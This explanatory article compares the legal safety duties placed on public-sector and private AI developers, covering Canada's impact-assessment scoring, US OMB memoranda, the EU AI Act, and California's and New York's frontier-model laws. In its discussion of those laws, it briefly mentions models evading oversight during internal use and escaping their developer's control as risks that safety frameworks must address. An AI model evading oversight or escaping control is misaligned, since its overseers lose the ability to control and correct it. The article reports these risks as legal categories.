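# Should Public-Sector and Private AI Developers Face Different Safety Duties?

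## Who counts as a public-sector AI developer, and what is a safety duty?

A public-sector AI developer is a government agency, national laboratory, state university or other publicly controlled body that trains or substantially modifies an AI model. A safety duty is a legal requirement for a developer, whether a public body or a company, to look for harm its model could do, tell others about the model's risks, or report what has gone wrong.

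Some of these duties apply to government bodies that use AI but not to comparable private users, while others, including those in the frontier-model laws of California and New York, apply to companies but not to governments. Whether this difference makes sense depends partly on who builds AI, and the line between government and company is harder to draw than it may seem.

### Between government and company

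The clearest example of a public-sector AI developer is an agency whose own staff develop the model. In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent of the National Weather Service, announced a set of AI forecasting models that it now uses in daily operations. Its scientists started from GraphCast, a weather model by Google DeepMind, and fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on NOAA's own analyses of the state of the atmosphere. They also obtained 31 slightly different versions by saving the model at several points during training, according to NOAA's *What is Project EAGLE?*. How much the versions' forecasts differ gives forecasters a measure of uncertainty. The fine-tuned model improved on Google's original, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

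Many US national laboratories are harder to classify as public or private, because the government owns the site and a contractor runs it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) calls this arrangement "government-owned, contractor-operated" (GOCO). It dates from the Manhattan Project, and Congress kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* says that the government sets research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. At Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, the contractor has been UChicago Argonne LLC, a private company that the University of Chicago created to run the laboratory. The company employs the staff, but the government owns the supercomputer. Argonne National Laboratory's *AuroraGPT*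 describes the laboratory's AI project as a pilot, which aims to build scientific models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. The DOE's national laboratories also work on the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to build AI for science.

State universities also build models. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The developers publish the model along with its training data and code, under a licence that allows commercial use.

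A state can also own a developer that operates mostly like a business. China Telecom, which Silicon UK's *China Telecom Trains 1 Trillion-Parameter AI Model Using Domestic Chips* describes as state-owned, sells telecommunications services and has an AI laboratory. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that the laboratory trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Huawei chips. The laboratory has also openly released a smaller related model.

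Some AI developers are consortia that mix public money and private partners, so public funding does not always mean public control. The European Commission ran a competition for a model of more than 400 billion parameters with the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body behind Europe's shared supercomputers. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* (2026) names the winner as EUROPA, a group led by an Italian company, Domyn. OpenEuroLLM, an older project, has a different balance. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) lists 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres, with a Czech university as coordinator and a company, AMD Silo AI, as co-leader.

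A supplier with a government contract is at the private end of the range. OpenAI, for example, remains a private developer however many soldiers use its product. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to leading US AI companies (CDAO, 2025). The contracts with OpenAI and with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI were worth up to $200 million each, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At the end of August 2026, military versions of both companies' chatbots joined Google's Gemini on the department's internal platform, GenAI.mil, which already had 1.7 million users.

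How much of this public work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time? California and New York give that term a number: a foundation model (one that others can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The size of a model does not show by itself whether it crosses the line. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

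where N is the number of parameters active for each token, a word or piece of a word, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. China Telecom's model activates about 17 billion of its 285 billion parameters per token. Each token therefore costs roughly 10^11 operations, and pretraining would have to run through nearly a thousand trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Developers usually train on some tens of trillions. A 400-billion-parameter model that used every parameter on every token would get there after about 42 trillion, so EUROPA's model could land on either side, depending on its design. Apertus has no such ambition; one of its leaders told CSCS that competing with private frontier models was not the point. The strongest models known to the public all come from companies.

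### Developing and deploying

A developer trains or substantially modifies a model, and a deployer puts it to use. NOAA does both. Different organisations fill these roles for Apertus. The Swiss institutions develop it, and the Canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. A separate organisation offers it to users abroad as its "official international deployer" (Public AI, *With love, from Switzerland*, 2025).

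The distinction matters because legal duties usually depend on the role. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for something close to developer. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The definitions of provider and deployer both expressly mention public authorities and agencies. An agency that commissions a system from a contractor and launches it under the agency's name can therefore be a provider.

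An agency that adapts someone else's model is hard to classify as either a developer or a user. NOAA's fine-tuning changed what GraphCast could do, but most adaptation is lighter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a body that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used in the original training. Few agencies will come near that threshold. An agency below it may still be the provider of the *system* it has built around the model, with whatever duties the Act attaches to that system. The law firm Freshfields reads the EU guidance to mean that when a consortium builds a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself.

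Much public-sector AI is a bought product in this middle ground. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which 102 ran on Microsoft's Copilot, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Most entries give no details of how the tool was developed. Among the 1,600 or so that do, contractors built or helped to build about 63%, and 72% of those in full deployment, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, an official account of an earlier inventory, reported that about half of all uses were developed in-house. That figure doesn't show who trained the underlying models, since an agency's programmers can write their own application around a model the agency bought.

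Cost is a large part of why agencies buy AI instead of building it. Training a modern model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, data on the scale of the web, and engineers who can run a supercomputer efficiently. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes this as beyond the reach of all but well-funded companies and state-backed institutions. Agencies also lack the staff to build models. Brookings found that just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the US federal government has advertised since 2016 explicitly mentioned AI skills.

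When an agency buys a model from a company, the agency knows whom it will use the model on and the company knows how it trained the model, so a safety duty on one of them may be hard to meet without information from the other. Agencies are still learning what to ask for. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agencies it examined were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

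### The three duties

An *impact assessment* is a documented study, made before or during use, of whom an AI system could harm and how the body responsible will limit that harm. It is meant to find problems while they are still easy to fix. A benefits agency, for instance, would check whether a fraud-detection tool flags disabled claimants more often than others, test it on past cases, and decide who will review disputed results. A frontier developer has the same task but considers other dangers, such as whether its model would help someone attack a power grid. Risk management of this general kind is the most common element of government rules on AI development, according to the Global Network Initiative's *“Hard” Governance in AI Development*.

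A *transparency duty* is a legal requirement to publish information about a model, its use or its risks, or to give that information to a regulator. It lets outsiders check what the developer says about itself. Tan and colleagues point out that researchers who have a model but not its training data or methods can only observe what it produces, which is too little to verify a safety claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a working group of academics that California's governor convened, calls for more disclosure in five areas. Mondaq's *California releases comprehensive report for AI governance* lists these as data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models once in use. Major companies scored an average of 15% on the last of these in a 2024 transparency index. Disclosing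 information only to a regulator protects secrets better than publishing it, but fewer people can check it.

*Incident reporting* is a duty to tell an authority, within a set time, about a specified failure, harm or security breach. Aviation and medicine have long used such reporting to help others learn from one operator's accident. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A system that unlawfully discriminated against housing applicants could therefore cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone. The California working group warned that "adverse events" are difficult to define and that governments need enough staff to read the reports, according to Inside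 Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

All three are duties to produce information, and none of them by itself stops anyone from releasing a model. An analysis for the California State Assembly presented this as a strength of the state's frontier bill, whose "very light-touch approach" relied on transparency to bring about safety and accountability.

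### Why the law separates public from private

Lawyers in many countries have long held that a private person or company may do whatever the law does not forbid, while a public body may do only what some law empowers it to do. In the 1990s, for example, Somerset County Council in England banned stag hunting on land it owned, largely because councillors thought hunting cruel. A private landowner could have banned it for that reason or for none. The courts quashed the council's ban because the council had not tied its decision to the statutory purpose for which it held the land.

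Public bodies also owe people a fair procedure and must often give reasons for their decisions. In the United States, the Constitution's due process clauses generally bar a government agency from taking away someone's welfare benefits without notice and a chance to contest the decision, and courts can set aside arbitrary agency decisions. A shop can stop serving a customer without a hearing, though it must obey statutes such as those against discrimination. Constitutional rights also mostly bind the state. The First Amendment limits what the US government may do about a citizen's speech but leaves a private website largely free to delete it.

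The AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon after pressing it to agree not to use the company's models for autonomous weapons or surveillance. An ordinary customer in such a dispute would take its business elsewhere, but the Pentagon went further and designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in late August 2026 a judge ruled the designation unlawful.

Some bodies fall between the public and private sectors, and courts do not always classify them by legal form. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the US Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government for First Amendment purposes, although its founding statute said it was not a government agency. The government had created Amtrak for public ends and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Public funding alone was not enough in *Rendell-Baker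 v. Kohn* (1982), where the Court held that a private school did not act as the state when it dismissed staff, even though public funds covered at least 90% of its budget. By that reasoning, a state-owned AI company might have constitutional duties that a heavily subsidised consortium does not. At least one definition in the AI Act also depends on function. Under the Act, a law enforcement authority includes any body that national law entrusts with public powers for policing, whoever owns it.

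### Four ways to assign the duties

A legislature can combine these distinctions in four main ways. A *government-stricter regime* puts heavier duties on public bodies than on companies for comparable AI. A *company-stricter regime* does the reverse, either by setting a higher standard for companies or by exempting the state. An *equal-duty regime* applies the same legal text to every developer, public or private. A *layered regime* sets a common minimum based on what a model can do, and adds duties for anyone who uses the model to exercise public power, including a private contractor acting for an agency.

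## Which rules ask more of governments than of companies?

The most detailed rule of this kind is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It requires federal departments to assess any system that makes, or helps to make, an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive took effect in April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply, according to *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. It does not apply to a Canadian bank that uses the same software to turn down a loan. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that would have required companies to assess risks, lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

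The directive covers about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to any technology, not only machine learning, that replaces or assists an official's judgement, even if an official makes the final decision. It covers a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an official, but not one that points people to the right government website. Purchased systems are covered as well as those built in-house. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its founding statute, and national security systems and research are also excluded. A federal laboratory could therefore train a very large model without having to assess it under the directive until a department used it on a real client.

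### Scoring a benefits system in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department completes it when it begins designing a system and again shortly before launch, and then publishes the final results.

Suppose a department buys a language model to read applications for disability benefits, summarise the medical evidence and recommend approval or refusal to an officer. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a similar real tool, which summarises veterans' disability applications and links back to the original records, though officials use it to review files and not to obtain a recommendation. The hypothetical system might score as follows.

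| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Invented score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 | Applicants are vulnerable and the programme attracts public scrutiny |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 | An outside company developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 | Its outputs are hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 | It concerns social assistance |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 | A wrong refusal can cost someone months of income |
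| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 | It reads medical records, mostly free text, from several sources |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 | |

A score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III, "high impact". If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 of the 77, the tool takes 15% off the risk score; with 61 or fewer, there is no reduction. The 15% reduction would bring the invented system down to 81.6 points, or 48%, which is Level II.

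That one point matters a good deal, because the level determines whether a human has to make the decision:

| Level | Share of maximum | Outside experts who must review it | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The system | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A human | The department's top official |
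| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The approval rules in the table come from the 2023 version of the directive. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 revision, proposed that a senior official approve Level I and II systems too. The draft left the rules on human decision-makers essentially unchanged.

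Other duties grow with the level. Under the 2023 text, a department using a Level I system has to publish only a general explanation of common results. From Level II, it must tell people in advance that it uses automation, explain the particular decision to anyone it refuses a benefit, and analyse the system's effects by gender and other characteristics. At every level, it must also test for bias, monitor results, consult its lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision.

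Published assessments show how the points add up. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a model that sorted a backlog of old employment insurance claims by whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the "no change" files. Using personal information added four points, and using several data sources added four more. The model was about 90% accurate at identifying claims with no change. The department estimated that claimants wrongly put in that group would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. It rated the economic impact "little to no", which added one point.

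That system scored 27 points and was placed in Level II. A later employment insurance system scored 30 but was placed in Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The most likely explanation is that the maximum score rose in between, since World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the secretariat adjusted the scoring as it added questions. This makes levels from different years hard to compare. The weights are also policy choices, and nobody has shown that a benefits decision starts to need a human at 51%.

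The directive applies only to government. When the secretariat updated it in 2025, the advertising trade body IAB Canada suggested in its *Policy Summer Reading List* that the rules might be an early sign of wider policy.

### "High-impact" AI in US civilian agencies

The United States has a simpler scheme, with one threshold instead of four levels. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses qualify, including deciding who receives important federal benefits, diagnosing patients, and estimating for law enforcement the risk a particular person poses. An agency's chief AI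 officer can decide that a presumed use doesn't meet the definition, but must document why.

High-impact AI triggers seven minimum practices. The agency must:

- test the system before deployment, in conditions like those it will meet in use;
- complete a written impact assessment;
- monitor performance and adverse effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight, with a way to intervene;
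- offer people a route to a human review or appeal;
- consult users and the public.

The impact assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing.

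Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of the reasons for it.

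The requirement to publish an inventory of AI uses, the source of the 3,611 count for 2025, also applies only to government. Agencies update their inventories every year and mark which uses are high-impact. A private hospital that buys the same diagnostic software as a veterans' hospital doesn't have to list it for OMB, though medical-device and privacy law may well apply to both hospitals.

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a memorandum from March 2024. Despite the change of administration, it kept the provisions for chief AI officers, inventories, impact assessments, testing, monitoring, appeals and waivers. OMB merged two older categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, into one. It also dropped several protections for people affected by rights-impacting AI. The earlier memorandum had required agencies to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, to notify people when AI contributed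 to a decision against them, and, where practicable, to let people opt out in favour of a human. The loss of notification weakens the right to appeal, because someone who does not know that software recommended a refusal may not know what to contest. Other laws still require agencies to explain many benefit decisions, but not necessarily to mention AI.

### Public authorities under the EU AI Act

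The EU AI Act mostly applies the same rules to public and private bodies. An exception is Article 27, which requires certain deployers of high-risk AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. If a ministry and a car manufacturer buy the same high-risk software to rank job applicants, only the ministry must carry out the assessment.

Private organisations that provide public services must also carry out the Article 27 assessment. The Act's preamble links such services to education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice, so a private hospital or housing association could be covered. The duty also applies to banks that use AI to judge a person's creditworthiness, and to insurers that use it to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. The drafters evidently cared about what a body can do to a person as well as who owns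 it. High-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as the management of a water supply, is exempt from Article 27 even when a public authority runs it.

In the assessment, the deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It also sets out the specific risks to those people, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act's rules on high-risk AI. Regulators do not have to approve the assessment before the system goes into use.

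Registration separates public from private deployers more sharply. Every provider of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, public or private, must register it in an EU database. Public authorities must also register as deployers, record each use, and include a summary of the fundamental rights assessment. They may not use a system that its provider failed to register. Neither the manufacturer with the recruitment software nor the bank has such a duty, although the bank must write an assessment. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the database.

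None of this applies yet. Article 27 and the registration duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start for these systems to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. This exemption has no end date for companies, but the Act as adopted in 2024 requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030.

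### A treaty that lets states choose

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature on 5 September 2024, treats public and private AI activities differently. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. A country that joins must apply the convention in full to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, it must "address" the risks, but it may either apply the convention's obligations directly to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen.

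The convention's obligations are broad and include assessing and limiting risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, keeping documentation that lets affected people challenge a decision, and telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. Unlike the Canadian directive, the convention covers a system's whole life cycle, so in principle it applies to a public-sector developer before anyone deploys the model. But its research exemption removes much of this early coverage. It excludes systems that are still in development and not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

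Negotiators settled on this split because some governments, including the United States, resisted a treaty that would bind their companies directly. Critics objected that a country could sign and impose almost no duties on its largest AI developers. The convention requires states to address private risks, but "appropriate measures" could mean voluntary guidance. The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada and Japan have signed. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025 it was still not in force.

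### Britain and the American states

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The short part of the record explains in plain language what the tool does and why the department uses it. The longer part names the supplier and describes the technical design, the data, the role of human staff, the risks and any impact assessments. The government made the standard mandatory for departments in February 2024 and extended it to public bodies that deliver services at arm's length from ministers. It remains government policy rather than statute, and local councils, which run social care and many other services, can choose whether to use it.

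Several American states have gone further and passed laws governing their own agencies. A 2023 Connecticut act requires a public inventory, updated every year, of the AI systems that state agencies use, including the name of each vendor. Since February 2024, a Connecticut agency may not introduce an AI system without first assessing whether it would cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact, and may not introduce it if the agency's head concludes that it would. Vermont's 2022 act is milder. It set up a division of AI in the state's technology agency to keep an inventory of the automated decision systems that the state develops, uses or buys. The act explicitly includes systems the state develops, while most such laws are written with purchased systems in mind.

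Two Texas acts passed in 2025 ask more of government than of companies. Senate Bill 1964 covers only government, and calls for an assessment of any system meant to make, or be a controlling factor in, a consequential decision. The agency or its vendor must describe the system's limitations and the risk of unlawful harm. House Bill 149 regulates both sectors but places some duties only on government. Since January 2026, Texas agencies have had to tell people when they are interacting with AI. They also may not give citizens a "social score", a rating of their behaviour that leads to unfair treatment. The act does not require an ordinary company to disclose that its chatbot is AI, although it may require this in healthcare.

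Almost all these rules apply because a public body is *using* AI on people. They barely cover how a government should train a model, and don't specifically cover whether the model could help someone make a weapon. They also cover assessment and publication much more fully than incident reporting. The Canadian draft of 2024 would have departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrule the system so that the departments can learn from them, but it sets no deadline for telling an outside authority.

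### What an agency can learn from its supplier

Because most of these duties fall on the deployer, a public body often has to assess a system that somebody else built. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) examines this in British local government, focusing particularly on services for children with special educational needs. It draws on interviews with 17 policymakers, practitioners and specialists between June and August 2025. One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they ask for changes to a product. Another said that the market has very few specialist providers, and that they want to add their own proprietary AI and charge councils for it. A council in that position would struggle to insist on seeing test results.

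Councils also have few people who could interpret such results. Only 2% of local public-sector staff have a digital or data background, against 6% across the public sector, according to government figures that one interviewee cited. Participants said data protection and equality assessments were useful, but good practice was realistic only for councils with enough capacity. Lyu and colleagues found that councils rarely discussed error rates and rarely had agreed ways to measure them. In special educational needs, interviewees described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI often lacked the authority or ability to act. Lyu and colleagues present their small sample as illustrative. The study also did not examine what suppliers disclose, so it is better evidence of councils' weak bargaining position than of secrecy by vendors.

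Under Canada's scoring rules, missing information can weaken a duty on paper as well as in practice. If a department does not know the answer to a question, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score. Take the invented benefits system again, without any reduction for mitigation. Suppose its supplier will not say how it trained the model or where the data came from, and the unanswered questions account for 12 of the system's 96 points. The score falls to 84, just under 50% of the maximum, and the system moves from Level III to Level II, where the directive does not require a human to make the final decision.

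There are some safeguards against this. The older questionnaire asked whether the algorithm was a trade secret and gave no points for "no", so a trade secret presumably raised the risk score. Outside reviewers are also supposed to check the answers before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* makes the department responsible for getting documents from outside developers, and suggests that reviewers see where the data came from, how the model performed and evidence of bias testing. Reviewers should have access to the model itself "where possible", which leaves room for a supplier to refuse.

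A government can also use its contracts to get access to the software it buys. The 2023 Canadian directive required departments to obtain every released version of the proprietary software they used, and to keep the right to test it, or have outsiders test it, for a specific audit, investigation or court case. This is sensible for a program installed on the department's own computers, but poorly suited to a large language model, which typically runs on the supplier's servers and which the supplier may replace several times a year. A right to test during an investigation also does little to help an official who has to fill in the questionnaire before launch.

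OMB has taken a more modest approach. In its purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, it tells US agencies to write contracts that let them carry out the minimum practices for high-impact AI. In December 2025 it added that agencies buying language models should obtain basic documents such as a model card, in which the developer describes a model's uses, tests and limits, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (its trained parameters). The December instructions were part of a campaign for politically "unbiased" AI, but the documents would also be useful in an impact assessment.

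Public authorities in Britain have a statutory duty to consider how their actions affect equality, a duty that private companies generally do not share. South Wales Police used facial recognition software to look for wanted people in crowds, and in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer, the Japanese company NEC, would not release details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but said it did not relieve the police of their duty. On that reasoning, an agency that cannot get enough information to assess a system should not use it.

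For a council with one or two possible suppliers, that may mean having no system at all. The AI Act takes a less drastic approach and puts a matching duty on the supplier. The provider of a high-risk system must give every deployer instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks, and Article 27 requires public bodies to use that information in their assessments. Until December 2027, public bodies will have to negotiate for this information.

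## Which rules bind companies and leave governments out?

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish some of what a public buyer would want to know, whether or not any government buys from them. New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties without being specific enough. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to the law firm DWT's guide, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

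Neither act has a general exemption for government developers. Whether a public body has to comply depends mostly on how each act defines a developer.

### What developers have to publish

Both acts apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. The developer must have used that much computing power itself, or intend to, so an agency does not become a frontier developer by using a company's frontier model, building applications on it or lightly fine-tuning it.

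Many of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and outside testing | No | Yes |
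| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking these duties | None specified | $1 million per violation; in New York, $3 million for repeat violations |

The safety framework is the closest equivalent to an impact assessment in these acts. In it, a company explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it will reduce the danger, how it uses outside testers and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the risk that a model will evade oversight while the company's own staff are using it.

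The framework covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that wrongly recommended refusing thousands of disability claims would not meet this definition, although the Canadian questionnaire is meant to catch exactly that kind of model.

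Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and may change them if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but neither act sets a minimum level of safety that the framework must reach. The California Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. Much of SB 53 therefore turns an industry practice into a legal duty, which may help explain why it fits public bodies awkwardly.

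The basic report contains much less. It gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this shows whether the model is dangerous. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing could train a frontier model and publish only the basic report. The Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a developer that can pay for 10^26 operations is not obviously behind it.

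The revenue test suits public developers even less well. A large state university with hospitals easily takes in $500 million a year. A national laboratory may spend more than that, but nearly all its money comes from the government's budget. Neither act specifies whether such funding counts as "gross revenues".

A developer must publish a report only when it *deploys* a model, which means making it available to a third party for a purpose other than developing or evaluating it. A laboratory that kept its model in-house would have no report to publish, even if the acts applied to it. If it counted as a large developer, it would still have to publish a safety framework that covers its internal use of the model. Developers of any size may redact trade secrets and information whose release could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and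 why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York adds its own duties. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement identifying its main owners. It must also pay a share of the costs of the office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee the act. That office can make further rules, including new publication requirements, while California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is also shorter than California's.

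### Is a government a "person"?

On the natural reading of New York's act, a state agency or federal department cannot be a frontier developer, however large a model it trains. The act's definition of "person" lists individuals, partnerships, companies, corporations and several other kinds of body, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is also nongovernmental. It is less clear whether the act covers state-owned companies. China Telecom, for example, is a corporation, but a court might not consider it "nongovernmental".

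SB 53 does not define "person". California courts traditionally read general words in a statute as excluding government agencies unless the statute expressly includes them, as Justice Corrigan (2024) explained for the state's Supreme Court in *Stone v. Alameda Health System*. In that case, two public hospital workers had sued over missed meal and rest breaks. The court decided that the Legislature had not meant the break requirements to cover public employers, partly because the relevant definition of "person" listed only kinds of entities associated with the private sector.

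The California Legislature can include governments in a law by saying so, as it did in *Public Resources Code section 21066*, part of the state's environmental review law. That section defines "person" to include cities, counties, the state and its agencies, and, as far as federal law permits, the United States. SB 53 has no similar language, and its findings refer to "companies" and "industry actors".

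As Corrigan explained, however, the rule excludes an agency only where including it would infringe the government's sovereign powers. The usual statement of this limit comes from a 1976 case involving the governing board of the University of California, one of the public bodies more likely to train a very large model. Publishing a model's release date and intended uses would hardly impair the university's ability to govern. A $1 million penalty might infringe those powers, since early decisions treated a new right to sue the state as an infringement. A court could conceivably require the university to publish a report but refuse to fine it for failing to do so. SB 53 is more naturally read as not applying to state agencies, but whether it applies to a state university is uncertain.

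SB 53 may also help create public-sector developers. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be part of the University of California if possible, though the plan goes ahead only if the Legislature funds it. The cluster is meant to support "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, but the act adds no safety duties for public bodies that might train models on it.

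The definition matters less for federal agencies, because a state generally cannot regulate the federal government's own operations without the consent of Congress. But it matters more for contractors that run federal laboratories. One of them, UChicago Argonne LLC, is a limited liability company, which New York's definition expressly includes. California's courts have distinguished public bodies from private operators before. In *Wells v. One2One* (2006), the Supreme Court of California held that charter schools and their operators could be sued under the state's False Claims Act, but public school districts could not. A laboratory contractor could still argue that it was acting for the federal government. In California it could also rely on an exception in SB 53, which does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

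### What the exclusions leave out

Both states' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government." This narrows the risks covered, but the company that built the model is still a frontier developer with all the usual duties.

Suppose a company sells the same model to the public and to the Pentagon. Its framework must address the risk that a criminal will use the model to attack a power grid without human supervision and cause $2 billion of damage. The company would not have to assess the risk of a military cyber unit lawfully doing the same to an enemy's grid. This exemption applies only to lawful federal activity, so the company must still assess risks from unlawful federal activity and from anything a state or city government does, lawful or not. The legislatures probably drew the line there because their power over federal operations is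 limited.

The exclusion also affects other duties that depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn that their company's activities pose a substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. An engineer who warned about a lawful military use would need protection from another law, unless the company had also broken SB 53. But if a company lost control of a model and somebody died, it would have to report the incident even if a federal agency had been using the model, because that part of the incident definition has no federal exception.

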